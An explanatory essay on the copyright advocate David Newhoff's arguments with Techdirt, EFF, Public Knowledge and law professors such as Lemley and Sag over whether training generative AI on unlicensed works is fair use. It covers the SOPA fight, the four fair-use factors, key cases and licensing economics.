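# David Newhoff's disputes with fair-use advocates over AI training

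## Who David Newhoff is and what fair use means

David Newhoff is an American writer who defends copyright. He ran a blog, The Illusion of More, from December 2011 to December 2025, and in its last years he often wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video on request. In AI training, companies run a model over a large body of text, images or sound and adjust its internal numbers, which requires copying the works. Newhoff holds that most of this copying infringes copyright when the works are unlicensed. His opponents hold that it is fair use, the rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act under which courts weigh four factors to decide whether to excuse unlicensed copying.

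The opponents are a loose group. Mike Masnick founded and edits the technology blog Techdirt, and according to his USENIX biography he also founded the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank. Masnick (2026) wrote in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* that AI training "absolutely is fair use". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit in San Francisco, takes the same side. In *EFF to Courts: Don't Rewrite Copyright Over AI Hype*, two of its lawyers, Noble and McSherry (2026), object to using copyright "to lock in existing gatekeepers". The group also includes Public Knowledge, a Washington nonprofit that works on internet and copyright policy. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Bryan Casey proposed "fair learning", a principle under which copying a work to learn its unprotected content would generally be fair use.

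There has been little direct debate between Newhoff and these fair-use advocates. He answered several people by name, including the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman, but none of them seems to have replied in print. Lemley and Public Knowledge have addressed the same subject as Newhoff, but there is no known exchange between them and him on AI training. He did quarrel with Masnick, but that was years earlier and about piracy.

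### A filmmaker turned advocate

Newhoff came to copyright from film production. In an interview on the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast, *Copyright Advocate & Author David Newhoff on State Sovereign Immunity*, he said he studied film and then worked for more than 20 years as an editor, director, writer and producer, mostly in New York. Around 2011 he did "a little bit of work" for the Copyright Alliance, which his friend Sandra Aistars then ran. The Copyright Alliance (2026) says it represents over two million individual creators and more than 15,000 organisations.

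Neither Newhoff nor his employer mentions any legal training. "I am not an attorney", he said in the interview, adding that he had been at it long enough to have something to say. He answered more than a dozen of the 30-odd questions in the US Copyright Office's 2023 public inquiry into AI. He does not accept every claim made by his own side. Some visual artists had argued in early lawsuits that everything an image generator produces is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Newhoff called that "not a very sound claim", because a derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression.

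He has also earned money from the cause. With Steven Tepp, a copyright lawyer who once worked at the Copyright Office, he founded RightsClick, a service that helps artists register their works and respond to infringement. He is now vice president for research and strategy at the Association of American Publishers, whose staff page, *Our Team*, lists his earlier work as writing and consulting for authors, artists, media companies and advocacy organisations. Creative Industries News reported the appointment in February 2026 in *Association of American Publishers names David Newhoff as Vice President of Research*.

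The association has a stake in the training cases and filed a brief supporting the music publishers suing Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Newhoff's blog posts predate his job there, and in a notice on The Illusion of More he asks readers not to attribute them to his current or previous employers. That request is fair, but his consulting work is still relevant because he was working for rights holders during at least part of the time he was blogging.

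Newhoff's one book on the subject, *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020), tells the story of an 1884 Supreme Court case over Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Wilde. The company that had copied the picture argued that a photograph was made by a mechanical process and had no author. The Court disagreed, pointing to Sarony's choices of pose, costume and light. Newhoff told the podcast that he picked the case because photography produced "the first truly machine made work", which forced a legal definition of authorship. The question of who, if anyone, is the author of an AI picture comes directly from that case. Newhoff distinguishes it from the separate question of whether a company may copy an author's works to train the system.

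### The quarrel of 2011 and 2012

Newhoff started writing about copyright during a fight in Congress. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), in the House, and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), in the Senate, took aim at foreign websites that dealt in pirated films and music. As first drafted, they would have let courts order American internet providers to block those sites' domain names, search engines to drop links to them, and payment and advertising firms to cut them off. A later version of SOPA made domain blocking optional. That did not satisfy Sherwin Siy of Public Knowledge, who said that the bill would still "encourage DNS blocking and filtering", in a remark that reached readers through Techdirt's *Wikipedia Explains, In Great Detail, How Even An Updated SOPA Hurts The Web & Wikipedia* (2011). (DNS is the system that turns a site's name into the address a computer needs.)

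Masnick (2012), one of the loudest critics, argued in *The Definitive Post On Why SOPA And Protect IP Are Bad, Bad Ideas* that the bills would do little about piracy and would have "massive unintended consequences". He also lobbied in person. Afterwards Masnick, Wilson and colleagues asked the film studios' chief lobbyist, in *An Open Letter To Chris Dodd*, to keep the conversation "out of Washington DC". On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia blacked out its site for a day in protest. Geist (2012) pointed out in *The Day the Internet Fought Back* that 162 million people saw the blackout page, compared with the 111 million who had watched the previous year's Super Bowl. Congress shelved both bills within days.

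Newhoff never accepted that the public had simply risen up against SOPA. In February 2025, The Illusion of More published his *The Copyright War Was Never Just About Copyright*, which blamed a "tech-funded campaign" and "outlandish lies". When a congressional staffer made the same charge in May 2012, Techdirt's *Congressional Staffers Still Can't Come To Terms With What Happened Over SOPA* dismissed it as "pure bunk". Neither account is quite right. The alarm had a basis, because the bills did include domain blocking. But the winners were hardly underdogs. Google's 2011 revenue was more than double that of all record companies combined, according to The Nation's *Kill the Internet—and Other Anti-SOPA Myths*, which still considered the bills badly flawed.

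The part of the 2025 post relevant to AI is about economics. Newhoff wrote that when he joined the fight in 2011, he "was lectured by Mike Masnick and others" that he did not understand creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and methods wipe out old businesses as an economy grows. People told Newhoff and his friends that they were clinging to buggy whips in an age of cars. He answered that these critics had left out the cases of "destruction without creation", in which the old livelihood disappeared and nothing replaced it.

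Newhoff is recalling this after some fourteen years, and he quotes nothing that Masnick wrote. No Techdirt post naming Newhoff has been found. He also does not say who brought up the buggy whips. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Electronics Association, did use the image against the record industry, in a statement preserved by Copyhype, a pro-copyright blog.

Masnick's own blog does support the gist, though. Techdirt's *You Can't Wait For The Perfect Business Model* (2009) conceded that "the process of creative destruction is a messy one at times", and added that replacements for the old models were already appearing, all of them experiments. Techdirt's *The Aftermath Of Napster* (2013) complained that record companies had treated technology firms as enemies when those firms were offering "wonderful new tools and services". Copyhype (2010) quoted Lemley making a similar argument, that industries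 which cry that the sky is falling at each new technology should not expect to be believed the next time, along with a blunter line from Masnick making the same point.

Masnick also had numbers. In January 2012, the month of the blackout, his company published a report, Floor 64's *The Sky Is Rising*, which asked whether the internet had "decimated the entertainment industry" or brought a renaissance, and came down for the renaissance. Hypebot (2012) listed the main findings:

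- The entertainment industry as a whole grew 66% from 1998 to 2010.
- Entertainment spending as a share of income rose 15% from 2000 to 2008.
- Employment in the sector grew 20%, and the figure for independent artists was 43%.

A trade association of technology companies, CCIA, sponsored the report, as Techdirt's *Announcing: Our New Sky Is Rising Report!* (2013) disclosed.

These figures only partly answer Newhoff, because they are totals and his complaint was about who gets the money. Techdirt's *NY Times: RIAA & MPAA Exaggerate Piracy Impact Stats* (2012) partly conceded the point, saying that people were spending more on entertainment but that "some of the money has gone elsewhere". That shift is the problem for songwriters who used to receive the money. And although the number of independent artists rose 43%, each artist's pay could still have fallen.

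Newhoff's evidence at the time was mostly testimony. An early post on The Illusion of More introduced the owners of ESL, an independent label that split its income evenly with its artists. The owners were telling young musicians to get a different job because "you can't make a living at this anymore". Scott Timberg collected much more reporting of this kind in his book *Culture Crash*. ArtsJournal's *Too many artists or not enough value* (2015) summarized his argument as being that free culture had left people unwilling to pay for art. The article called it debatable whether this was new or part of a longer decline.

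There is better evidence on whether people keep making creative works. Newhoff had warned that without copyright there might be fewer works as well as fewer professionals. *The Creative Destruction of Copyright*, a study of recorded music in Germany, found that under heavy digital copying the number of titles on sale grew and small labels seemed to thrive, although the industry's revenues fell. This supports Masnick on supply, but it doesn't quite refute Newhoff, because German musicians still had their rights, though these were harder to enforce, and he was complaining about falling revenues.

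Newhoff also defended an artist's right to refuse a use of their work, an argument that does not depend on sales figures. The Illusion of More's *Copyright Critics Don't Quite Get Artists* describes a hypothetical artist with family money who doesn't care about being paid. Without the right to refuse, this artist would have to put up with McDonald's using the work to sell hamburgers, and might well keep the work out of public view.

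Both men carried these positions into the argument over AI. Techdirt's *The Sky Is Rising 2024 Edition* (2024) said that the internet had "saved the content industries". In his 2025 post, Newhoff described the push for AI as a repeat of the old talk of inevitability. Much of the post is about the motives of technology's leading figures, whom he accused of contempt for individual rights and democracy. He may be right about some of them, but their motives would matter little to a judge deciding whether a particular act of copying was fair.

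### What training copies

The developer of a language model first gathers text by collecting web pages with automated programs, buying and scanning books, or downloading files, some of them pirated. This makes one set of copies, and cleaning the text and removing duplicates makes more. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. In training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. This repeats across billions or trillions of tokens.

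Training produces a very large set of numbers rather than a library of files. But models can reproduce some passages word for word or nearly so. Engineers call this memorisation, and the Association of American Publishers told the court in the Anthropic case that it is far more significant "than previously understood". A copyright owner may therefore complain of copying at three points: when the developer collects and prepares the works, in the finished model if it has memorised them, and in the model's output to users. The first is the hardest to deny. Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so a developer who downloads a whole novel without a licence needs a legal defence.

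### The four factors

Fair use is the excuse that developers plead. Under section 107 a court considers:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which weighs towards fair use.
2. The nature of the work. Copying a novel is harder to excuse than copying a table of facts.
3. The amount taken, in relation to the whole work. Training usually takes all of it.
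4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Newhoff summarizes the list in The Illusion of More's *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners Against AI*, but his fourth item is slightly narrower than the statute's. He asks whether the use "substitutes for a use" that belongs to the copyright owner, while the statute refers to any effect on the work's market or value. A good part of the later argument concerns this difference, because a model might hurt novelists without replacing any particular novel.

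The copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied protected expression, and the defendant then has to show that the copying was fair. In the Thomson Reuters case, one of the 2025 rulings on training, the judge held that the AI company bore this burden and had not presented enough facts about the market to meet it. Masnick dislikes this framing, and his 2026 post still links to a 2015 Techdirt piece arguing that fair use is a right, not a defence. The statute gives him some support, since it says that a fair use "is not an infringement". But courts still place the burden on the copier, and that can decide the issue when there is little evidence about harm.

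Judges weigh the factors together, without a formula, for a particular use by a particular defendant. A ruling on one company's legal search tool therefore does not settle a case about another company's song generator. Anyone who says that AI training is always fair use, or never is, is predicting how courts will decide a series of separate cases.

Two decisions dominate those predictions. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that Google's book scanning was fair use. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, without permission from the authors who sued. Users could search the full text but saw only snippets, and Google blocked parts of each book so that nobody could piece it together. The court reasoned that making books searchable was a highly transformative purpose that required copying them whole, and that the snippets were no real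 substitute for the books. Google's profit motive did not change the result, although the court said that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use".

In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the first fair-use factor favoured the photographer Lynn Goldsmith over Andy Warhol's foundation. Warhol had based a series of silkscreens on Goldsmith's portrait of the musician Prince. In 2016 the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court found that the use was commercial and that the photograph and the licensed image served substantially the same purpose, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. A new style or meaning was not enough to justify the borrowing, and the foundation had no other justification. The Court ruled only on that licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol had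 been entitled to make the silkscreens.

Newhoff welcomed the decision, writing on The Illusion of More that it restored "common sense" to the idea of transformative use. In the podcast interview, he read it as requiring "some element of comment on the original work" in a case like Warhol's. The Court treated comment on the original as one justification among others, and Google had not commented on the books it scanned. If comment were required in every case, training would fail the first factor, since a model's developer is not commenting on anything. Newhoff was more careful when the Copyright Office asked about the decision in 2023, answering that *Warhol* was not particularly informative on whether copying for training is inherently fair use.

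Both sides can use these cases because AI training partly resembles each of them. Like Google, an AI developer copies whole works in bulk for a purpose other than reading them. But Google's system pointed users to the books, while a generative model can produce the article or picture that a customer would otherwise have bought, which is closer to Goldsmith's complaint.

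## 2020 to early 2024: law professors argue that training is like learning

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that copyright law should generally "allow robots to learn". They wrote before most people had used generative AI and were thinking mainly of machines that recognise things, such as self-driving cars, dictation software and face scanners. Their main creative example was MuseNet, a program that could play a Mozart concerto in the style of Katy Perry.

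### The case for fair learning

Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the facts and ideas in a work free for anyone to use. A person can take the ideas from a book without copying it, but a developer training a machine has to put a copy of the whole work into the training set. If that copying infringes, the copyright owner gains control over the facts and patterns in the work as well. Lemley and Casey thought this was the wrong result when the developer had no interest in the expression. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, wants a photograph because it shows a stop sign, and doesn't care how the photographer framed or lit the scene.

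Courts had excused copying of this kind before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games publisher Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its games run on Sega's Genesis console. A federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade needed it to reach functional elements that copyright did not protect. Later courts extended the idea to plagiarism checkers and Google's book search. Lawyers call such copying "non-expressive use".

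Lemley and Casey also argued that licensing training data would be impractical. A training set can contain millions of works with nearly as many owners, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. Music has collecting societies that license songs in bulk, but nothing similar existed for AI training. A court can also award up to $150,000 per work in statutory damages, whatever the owner actually lost. Lemley and Casey concluded that if copyright claims succeeded, either developers would abandon the use and owners would not get paid, or only companies such as Google and Facebook, which had already collected the data for other purposes, would be able to compete. They also expected gaps in licensing to worsen systems such as facial recognition, which already makes more mistakes with small racial groups because it has fewer of their faces to learn from.

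The licensing argument was partly a prediction, and Lemley and Casey conceded that collecting societies for training might "eventually" appear. Large publishers have since sold licences to AI companies. Sag still argued in late 2025 that content licensing "cannot solve AI's training-data problem". He may be right about the open web, where nobody could trace the owners of hundreds of millions of pages, but the argument is much weaker for a novel sold by a publisher with a rights department.

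Under their proposed rule, if a developer copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts, a court should presume that the first of the four fair-use factors, purpose, favours the developer. It should not matter that the work is fiction or that the developer copied all of it. Market effect should outweigh the presumption only where the use directly interferes with the work's core market. Lost fees for a training licence would not be enough, since the owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide.

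Lemley and Casey set limits on their argument. They said that developers who train a system to make its own expressive works are copying "expression for expression's sake", and that the system may compete with the originals. They thought the learning itself might still be fair, as it is when a person learns music by singing other people's songs. But a program built to write a new pop song in Taylor Swift's style, or to translate a whole book, seemed to them "more substitutive than transformative". If its output was legally too similar to the original, fair use would probably not protect it. Their principle also would not normally excuse a company that copied a competitor's entire training database.

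In 2021 these looked like exceptions, but two years later most of the lawsuits were about them. *Fair Learning* would permit a language model to study how people ordinarily string words together, but the same model may go on to write stories. The article therefore gives qualified support at best for the view that training generative AI is always fair.

Lemley has also argued the point for a client. He was a partner in a law firm when the article came out, and he later represented Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books the company had used for training, according to the ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client*. He dropped Meta in January 2025 over what he called chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness". He still thought Meta was "on the right side" of the case and hoped it would win, SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area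 lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a client* (2025) reported. The article came out two years before the suit, so he did not write it for Meta. But he made his later statements partly as an advocate, and they deserve the same caution as Newhoff's consulting work.

### Newhoff's answer to Google Books

Newhoff does not seem to have replied to Lemley and Casey, but he addressed one of the precedents they relied on. In *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, published on The Illusion of More in late 2023, he argued that the court had excused Google's scanning because the search tool gave people information about the books. With generative AI, he wrote, what the developer extracts from the works only "informs" the machine. An image generator, in his account, learns to make pictures that look like a Renaissance painting but doesn't teach anyone about Renaissance painting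 or direct them to an actual example. He admitted in a footnote that this was "an oversimplification of what the AI can do".

The admission matters because the distinction describes a song generator well but fits a chatbot poorly, since people constantly ask chatbots about books and paintings. *Sega* is also awkward for Newhoff, because Accolade's engineers, not the public, learned about Sega's software from the copying. They used what they learned to sell games for Sega's own console. Newhoff could reply that those games had human authors, which leads to his main argument.

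Newhoff first made this argument in February 2023 and repeated it in mid-2024 in The Illusion of More's *Music Making Gen AI*. He reasons that copyright exists to promote authorship, and that the law recognises only human authors. Fair use is supposed to further copyright's purpose, so in his view a use that replaces human authors cannot be fair, however impressive the technology. Under this test, a system meant to generate songs with no human involvement fails before a judge reaches the four factors. His example was Anna Indiana, an AI "singer/songwriter", which he took as a primitive sign of what developers were aiming for.

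The test can also help a developer. Newhoff accepted that a person might "collaborate" with an AI tool, by writing detailed prompts or by uploading and altering their own work, and that this purpose could favour a finding of fair use. He later gave the example of Jason Allen, who said he had prompted the image generator Midjourney 624 times to get the picture he wanted. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use*, noted that the picture won first place in its category at the Colorado State Fair. Newhoff found Allen's claim to authorship plausible. But in The Illusion of More's *Generative AI's Analogs to Technological Disruptions of the Past*, he argued that having a minority of such users would make the song generators Suno and Udio at most "slightly transformative", because he thought their makers were mainly building toys for consumers.

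The authorship test is too broad as a general rule. In the Betamax case of 1984, the Supreme Court held that recording television programmes at home to watch later was fair use, although nobody becomes an author by taping a programme. Lemley and Casey similarly used home recording to argue that a use can be fair without producing anything new. A narrower version of the test, in which a use is unfair if it displaces authors, is compatible with Betamax because the video recorder didn't replace any screenwriters. But that version is largely an argument about market harm, which the fourth fair-use factor already covers.

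Newhoff expected judges to pass over his "threshold, constitutional question" and work through the fair-use factors as usual. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) recounts that the judges did so in the first two rulings on training language models with books, and that both held that training on lawfully acquired works was fair use.

### Sag and non-expressive use

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, agrees with Newhoff that only people can be authors. Sag (2023) told a Senate committee that copyright law "does not, and should not, recognize computer systems as authors". He thinks the legality of training depends instead on what the developer does with the copied works, and that extracting statistical patterns without passing the text on to anyone is a non-expressive use.

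Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag (2023) developed the point by describing machine learning as a form of text data mining, in which software analyses a large body of writing for patterns. Courts had already treated such mining as fair use. Quoting an earlier article by Sag, they said it was hard to explain why a researcher may run one kind of statistical analysis on data drawn from books but may not train a model, which performs another kind.

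The argument's weak point is its assumption that a trained model retains only patterns. Charlesworth (2025) identifies this as a standard part of the case for fair use, whose proponents admit the copying but maintain that the model does not incorporate the content of the works. That is false for any passage a model has memorised. Lemley and Casey had been more cautious, distinguishing machine learning from older text mining and conceding that some developers want the expression itself. The professors on the fair-use side therefore disagreed about whether generative AI was a special case, and Newhoff could have used this disagreement more than he did.

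### The dispute of December 2023

Newhoff's one direct argument with Sag and his colleagues began with a mix-up over documents. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, sent comments to the Copyright Office's inquiry into AI. The FTC suggested that training on protected work without consent might be an unfair method of competition, especially where it "diminishes the value" of a creator's existing or future works. The three professors also filed their reply with the Copyright Office. According to JD Supra, the FTC released a separate 43-page staff report on AI and the creative professions on 18 December.

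Newhoff mistook the professors' criticism of the FTC's earlier comment for an attack on the report. In *Things We Don't Need*, on The Illusion of More, he quoted a passage from the report that resembles the comment but leaves out the words about diminished value, which the professors had objected to most. He also pointed out that the report hardly mentions copyright, but this didn't answer their criticism of the comment.

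The professors wrote that competition normally reduces what producers earn, whether they sell novels and paintings or cars and groceries. They argued that an AI system's output infringes no copyright and is "lawful competition" if it is not substantially similar to any work the system was trained on. In their view, the FTC should not use its own powers to forbid what copyright law allows. They added in a footnote that two judges had already rejected the claim that every output is an infringing derivative work, which Newhoff also doubted.

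The first of Newhoff's two answers was that The New York Times, in its suit against OpenAI, and music publishers, in theirs against Anthropic, had presented compelling evidence of similar outputs. This does not answer the professors' point, which they had expressly limited to outputs that are not similar. Newhoff had also granted much of their premise a little earlier, writing on The Illusion of More that it was reasonable to expect most AI outputs to be non-infringing.

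His other answer was that authors do not compete as businesses do. He wrote that no novelist wants every reader's exclusive attention, whereas Meta wants people never to leave its platforms. Artists need one another, he argued, and a varied market is good for them and their audiences. He is partly right, because someone who enjoys one crime novel often buys another. But sellers compete whenever customers will take one's product in place of another's, even if no seller wants a monopoly. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator has therefore lost it to a competitor, even if illustrators don't see each other as rivals.

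Newhoff could have replied more forcefully that the professors' comparison with groceries overlooks how the competitor got its product. A rival grocer buys its own stock, while the AI developer copied the works of the people it now competes with. If that copying was unlawful, harmless outputs do not make it lawful. He came close to this argument in another post of the period, where he compared the developers' conduct to "looting a neighborhood" and then putting up legal barriers to stop the residents from recovering their losses. Even if every output is original, a large number of them might still count as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor, a theory called market dilution that the courts took up later.

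He also described the professors unfairly. He did quote their paragraph in full, so readers can check his summary, which was that it "does not matter if generative AI displaces human authors" and that "we should be eager to cross" that threshold. The first half is a harsh but recognisable account of their legal position, but he invented the second. They expressed no enthusiasm for replacing authors and never predicted that authors would disappear.

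The professors also complained about the FTC's evidence. Eleven of the twelve witnesses at its October event were individual creators or people representing them, and none came from a company developing AI. Newhoff agreed that policymakers should hear from all sides, but would not accept the complaint from "the anti-copyright crowd". He said creators were overdue some attention after years of Washington favouring technology companies. That may be true, but it doesn't make the evidence balanced. He did not answer the professors' argument that requiring permission would favour large AI companies over small ones.

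None of the three seems to have answered Newhoff. Techdirt's *FTC Continues To Wade Into Copyright Issues In AI Without Understanding Anything* quoted their paragraph with approval on 2 January 2024 and correctly treated the FTC's comment and its report as separate documents. The post does not mention him.

### Learning as artists learn

People who defend AI training often say that a machine learns from art as a human artist does. Newhoff attacked this comparison in *AIs Don't Learn Jack Shit About Art*, published on The Illusion of More. He was responding to an article by Peter Csathy, who also concluded that training is unlike human learning but, in Newhoff's view, took the comparison too seriously. Newhoff argued that artists do more than study the mechanics of earlier works. He said they turn experience into expression, which a machine can't do because it has no experience. He compared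 AI pictures to seashells on a beach, which can be beautiful but are not art because nobody made them.

This argument is about what art is, and a judge could accept all of it and still not know whether the copying was lawful. Lemley and Casey described machines as "remarkably slow learners" that need up to billions of examples, and asked only that people and machines be free to learn "in the way they naturally learn", so their case did not require machines to learn as people do.

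Columbia law professor Jane Ginsburg made the objection in legal terms in an interview quoted in the Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. She said nobody would sue an art student for making private sketches of a Velázquez, but these machines make copies "on a very, very big scale". Lemley and Casey agreed that machines have to copy works that people can simply read, but saw this as the reason for an exception. The comparison with human learning can explain why someone might want one, but a court still has to decide whether the law provides it.

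### Why Newhoff opposed a ban by Congress

In January 2024 Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, asked a Senate committee to have Congress clarify that using publishers' content for AI training and output is not fair use. Senator Josh Hawley thought this sounded reasonable, but Newhoff disagreed. He wrote in The Illusion of More's *"Fair Use" is Not a Great Business Plan* that such a law would be "preemptively unjust" to a developer whose particular facts might support the defence. He would not want Congress to rewrite section 107 even if The New York Times lost to OpenAI, though he thought copyright owners might then seek a separate provision for the new kind of harm. He advised AI investors that a company relying on fair use should budget for lawsuits.

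This fits his objection to calling training "inherently fair use", since he wanted courts to judge each case on its facts. It fits less well with the authorship test, which in his 2024 version came close to a blanket rule against systems that replace authors. The two are compatible only if a court first examines what a product does and who uses it.

He was also less sure that his side would win than his tone suggests. He thought the Times had the strongest case so far because it could show ChatGPT repeating its articles almost word for word. Two nonfiction authors who sued OpenAI days later, Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage, had no such evidence, and he called suits like theirs "the real nail-biter cases". He conceded that copyright law was "not quite designed to address the full scope" of the threat that generative AI posed to authors.

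## 2023 to early 2025: Techdirt, EFF and Public Knowledge on copyright as a remedy

Masnick, EFF and Public Knowledge argued that copyright is the wrong remedy for creators' losses to AI. In their view, training licences would mostly pay publishers and record labels, and would shut out developers who couldn't afford them. Masnick's think tank also denied that copyright applies to training at all.

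### The right to read

The Copia Institute answered the Copyright Office's inquiry on 30 October 2023 through its lawyer, Catherine Gellis. In *Comment of the Copia Institute*, Gellis described training as software reading works on behalf of the people who build it. She argued that developers may read all those works themselves and that the First Amendment lets them use tools to do so, just as a listener needs a record player to hear a record. She also argued that someone who may use a screen reader on one book should be able to use it on thousands.

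Gellis said the law should at least treat training as fair use, but she disliked even that position because it implies that reading with a tool could infringe copyright. Copia filed again in December, adding that the law does not punish people for reading a lot or fast, and that nobody can forbid a listener to play an LP at 45 rpm, according to Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office Again*.

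The comparison leaves out the copying. A screen reader doesn't need to keep the page it reads aloud, but a developer usually stores the works before training starts. Masnick answered a version of this objection in a reader comment under the December post on Techdirt. He pointed out that search engines store full copies of the pages they index, and that courts have found this to be fair use. His argument is better, but it relies on fair use, which Gellis had hoped to do without.

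Masnick made the reading comparison himself the week The New York Times sued OpenAI. In Techdirt's *The NY Times Lawsuit Against OpenAI Would Open Up The NY Times*, he saw no legitimate distinction between OpenAI scanning Times articles and Times reporters reading other people's work before writing their own. He also played down the near-copies of Times articles that had impressed Newhoff. The paper had obtained them by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 an article's web address, headline and first seven and a half paragraphs, then asking it to continue. Masnick thought such a narrow prompt left little room for a different result. He may be right that a shorter prompt would have produced something less similar, but the opening of an article doesn't contain the rest of it, which the model had most likely memorised in training.

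His prediction about the money holds up better. He wrote that a win for copyright owners would create "another corruptible collection point" and entrench the few AI companies that could afford to pay. He didn't expect reporters to receive any of the money. He recalled that the Times had once relicensed freelancers' articles to electronic databases without paying the writers, until the Supreme Court ruled against the paper.

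### EFF's case against training licences

EFF set out the policy argument most fully in February 2025. Masnick's site, Techdirt, ran the post as *AI And Copyright* and credited it to EFF's blog.

EFF argued that licensing would burden researchers, who have relied on fair use for a decade to mine large bodies of text. It cited studies finding more of this research in countries that protect it from copyright claims. Its scientific examples, telescope data and an AI system called AlphaFold that helps biologists understand proteins, are poor ones because both mainly involve facts about nature, which copyright doesn't protect. The burden would be real for scholars who study novels or web pages, but a court could excuse a university's text mining without excusing a commercial song generator.

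Like Lemley and Casey, EFF expected licences to entrench the richest developers. Its main example was Ross Intelligence, a start-up that asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, to build a legal search tool. Westlaw refused and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business. EFF's other example was Getty Images, which asked a court to order the destruction of the image generator Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards launched a generator trained on its own pictures. Both examples show how an owner can use copyright against a rival. They are weaker evidence about the price of licences, since Westlaw would not sell Ross one.

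EFF's argument is weaker on price. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, published later in 2025, reports that publishers hope for a licensing market of up to $30 billion within a decade, against an estimated $7 trillion for AI infrastructure over the same period. On those figures, the cost of computing keeps out far more small developers than licence fees would. The comparison is a little unfair to EFF, because the $30 billion covers voluntary deals, and a duty to license every work in a training set could cost much more. The big developers don't seem to want the advantage that licence fees would supposedly give them, and several have asked the White House to have training authorised by law, though a company can oppose a cost even when it would hurt smaller rivals more.

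The argument most relevant to Newhoff is about bargaining power. EFF borrowed an analogy from the writer Cory Doctorow, one of its advisers, who compared giving artists new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. It cited music streaming, where Google reportedly paid one record label more than $400 million and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% of a company now worth $100 billion. EFF said the labels often failed to share such payments with musicians, and it expected them to treat artists no better once they controlled AI.

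EFF proposed stronger antitrust enforcement, worker protections and privacy law instead. These might do some good, but the post doesn't explain how any of them would help a freelance illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator. If antitrust enforcement broke up a large AI company, the illustrator would still have to compete with the smaller companies that replaced it.

### Where Public Knowledge differs

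Public Knowledge filed its comments on the same day as Copia. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia and Rose (2023) likewise argued that training does not by itself infringe copyright, and that fair use would generally cover the copying needed to build a dataset, citing *Fair Learning* in support. They also noted that Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set holds around 80,000 gigabytes of images. They were right that a model that size can't contain all the images, but it could still have memorised some of them.

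Garcia and Rose were gloomier than EFF about who would benefit from AI. EFF emphasised that people without the skill or equipment to make pictures and films can now make them. Garcia and Rose thought the greatest benefit in the short to medium term would go to the large companies that buy creative work, which could "flood an already-crowded market" with cheap alternatives. They wrote that copyright has never secured a living wage for most creators, and they blamed the concentration of buyers for much of the problem.

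This fits awkwardly with their fair-use analysis, where they said AI models are not a market replacement for the works used in training. A publisher that fills its list with cheap AI novels will probably also sell fewer novels by people, which weakens the possible reply that fair use protects the sales of existing works, not artists' jobs.

Garcia and Rose also offered creators more than EFF or Copia did. They wanted AI companies to honour requests to leave a work out of training, and developers to publish their full training data where privacy allowed. Gellis had answered no when the Copyright Office asked whether copyright owners should be able to opt out, and EFF's 2025 post proposed neither measure. Garcia and Rose also recommended collective bargaining, citing the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the union sought contract limits on studios' use of AI.

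The opt-out would be voluntary, however, and ignoring it would not count as copyright infringement. Garcia and Rose wanted a separate means of enforcement but didn't specify one. They also acknowledged that developers generally can't remove one work's influence from a finished model without retraining it, so an artist who objected late would be protected only from future training.

### Newhoff on innovation

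Newhoff's main answer to the innovation argument is his 2024 post comparing generative AI with earlier technologies. In that post, which came out before EFF's, he criticizes the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group. He doesn't answer EFF or Masnick directly there, though he had joked on The Illusion of More that the Chamber might have bought its pro-AI campaign used from EFF's basement.

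On The Illusion of More, Newhoff objected to the claim that enforcing creators' rights can only "stifle innovation". He wrote that people had made the same claim to defend piracy and the "predatory models" of social and streaming platforms. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim, but it may still be right about AI, and Ross did go out of business. Newhoff also blamed streaming platforms for what happened to musicians, while EFF blamed the labels, though they could both be right.

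Masnick has used the comparison with piracy to argue the opposite. In Techdirt's *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* (2025), he likened the fear of AI flooding the market to the "debunked" idea that free downloads would stop people making music. The history of piracy gives little support to either man's argument, because a pirated song competes with the original recording of the same song, whereas a song generator produces new ones.

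Newhoff also rejected the claim that AI serves copyright's purpose simply by producing new works, and compared AI with the player piano. Congress decided in 1909 that the piano's paper rolls were copies of the composer's music, and he thought it would have been absurd for piano makers to claim that their machines served copyright's purpose by giving new performances. He did not mention that, under the same law, once a composer had allowed one company to make rolls of a song, any other company could make them too for a fixed fee of two cents each. A similar rule for AI training would pay authors and stop a company like Westlaw from shutting out a rival, but it would also take away authors' right to refuse, which Newhoff has defended for years.

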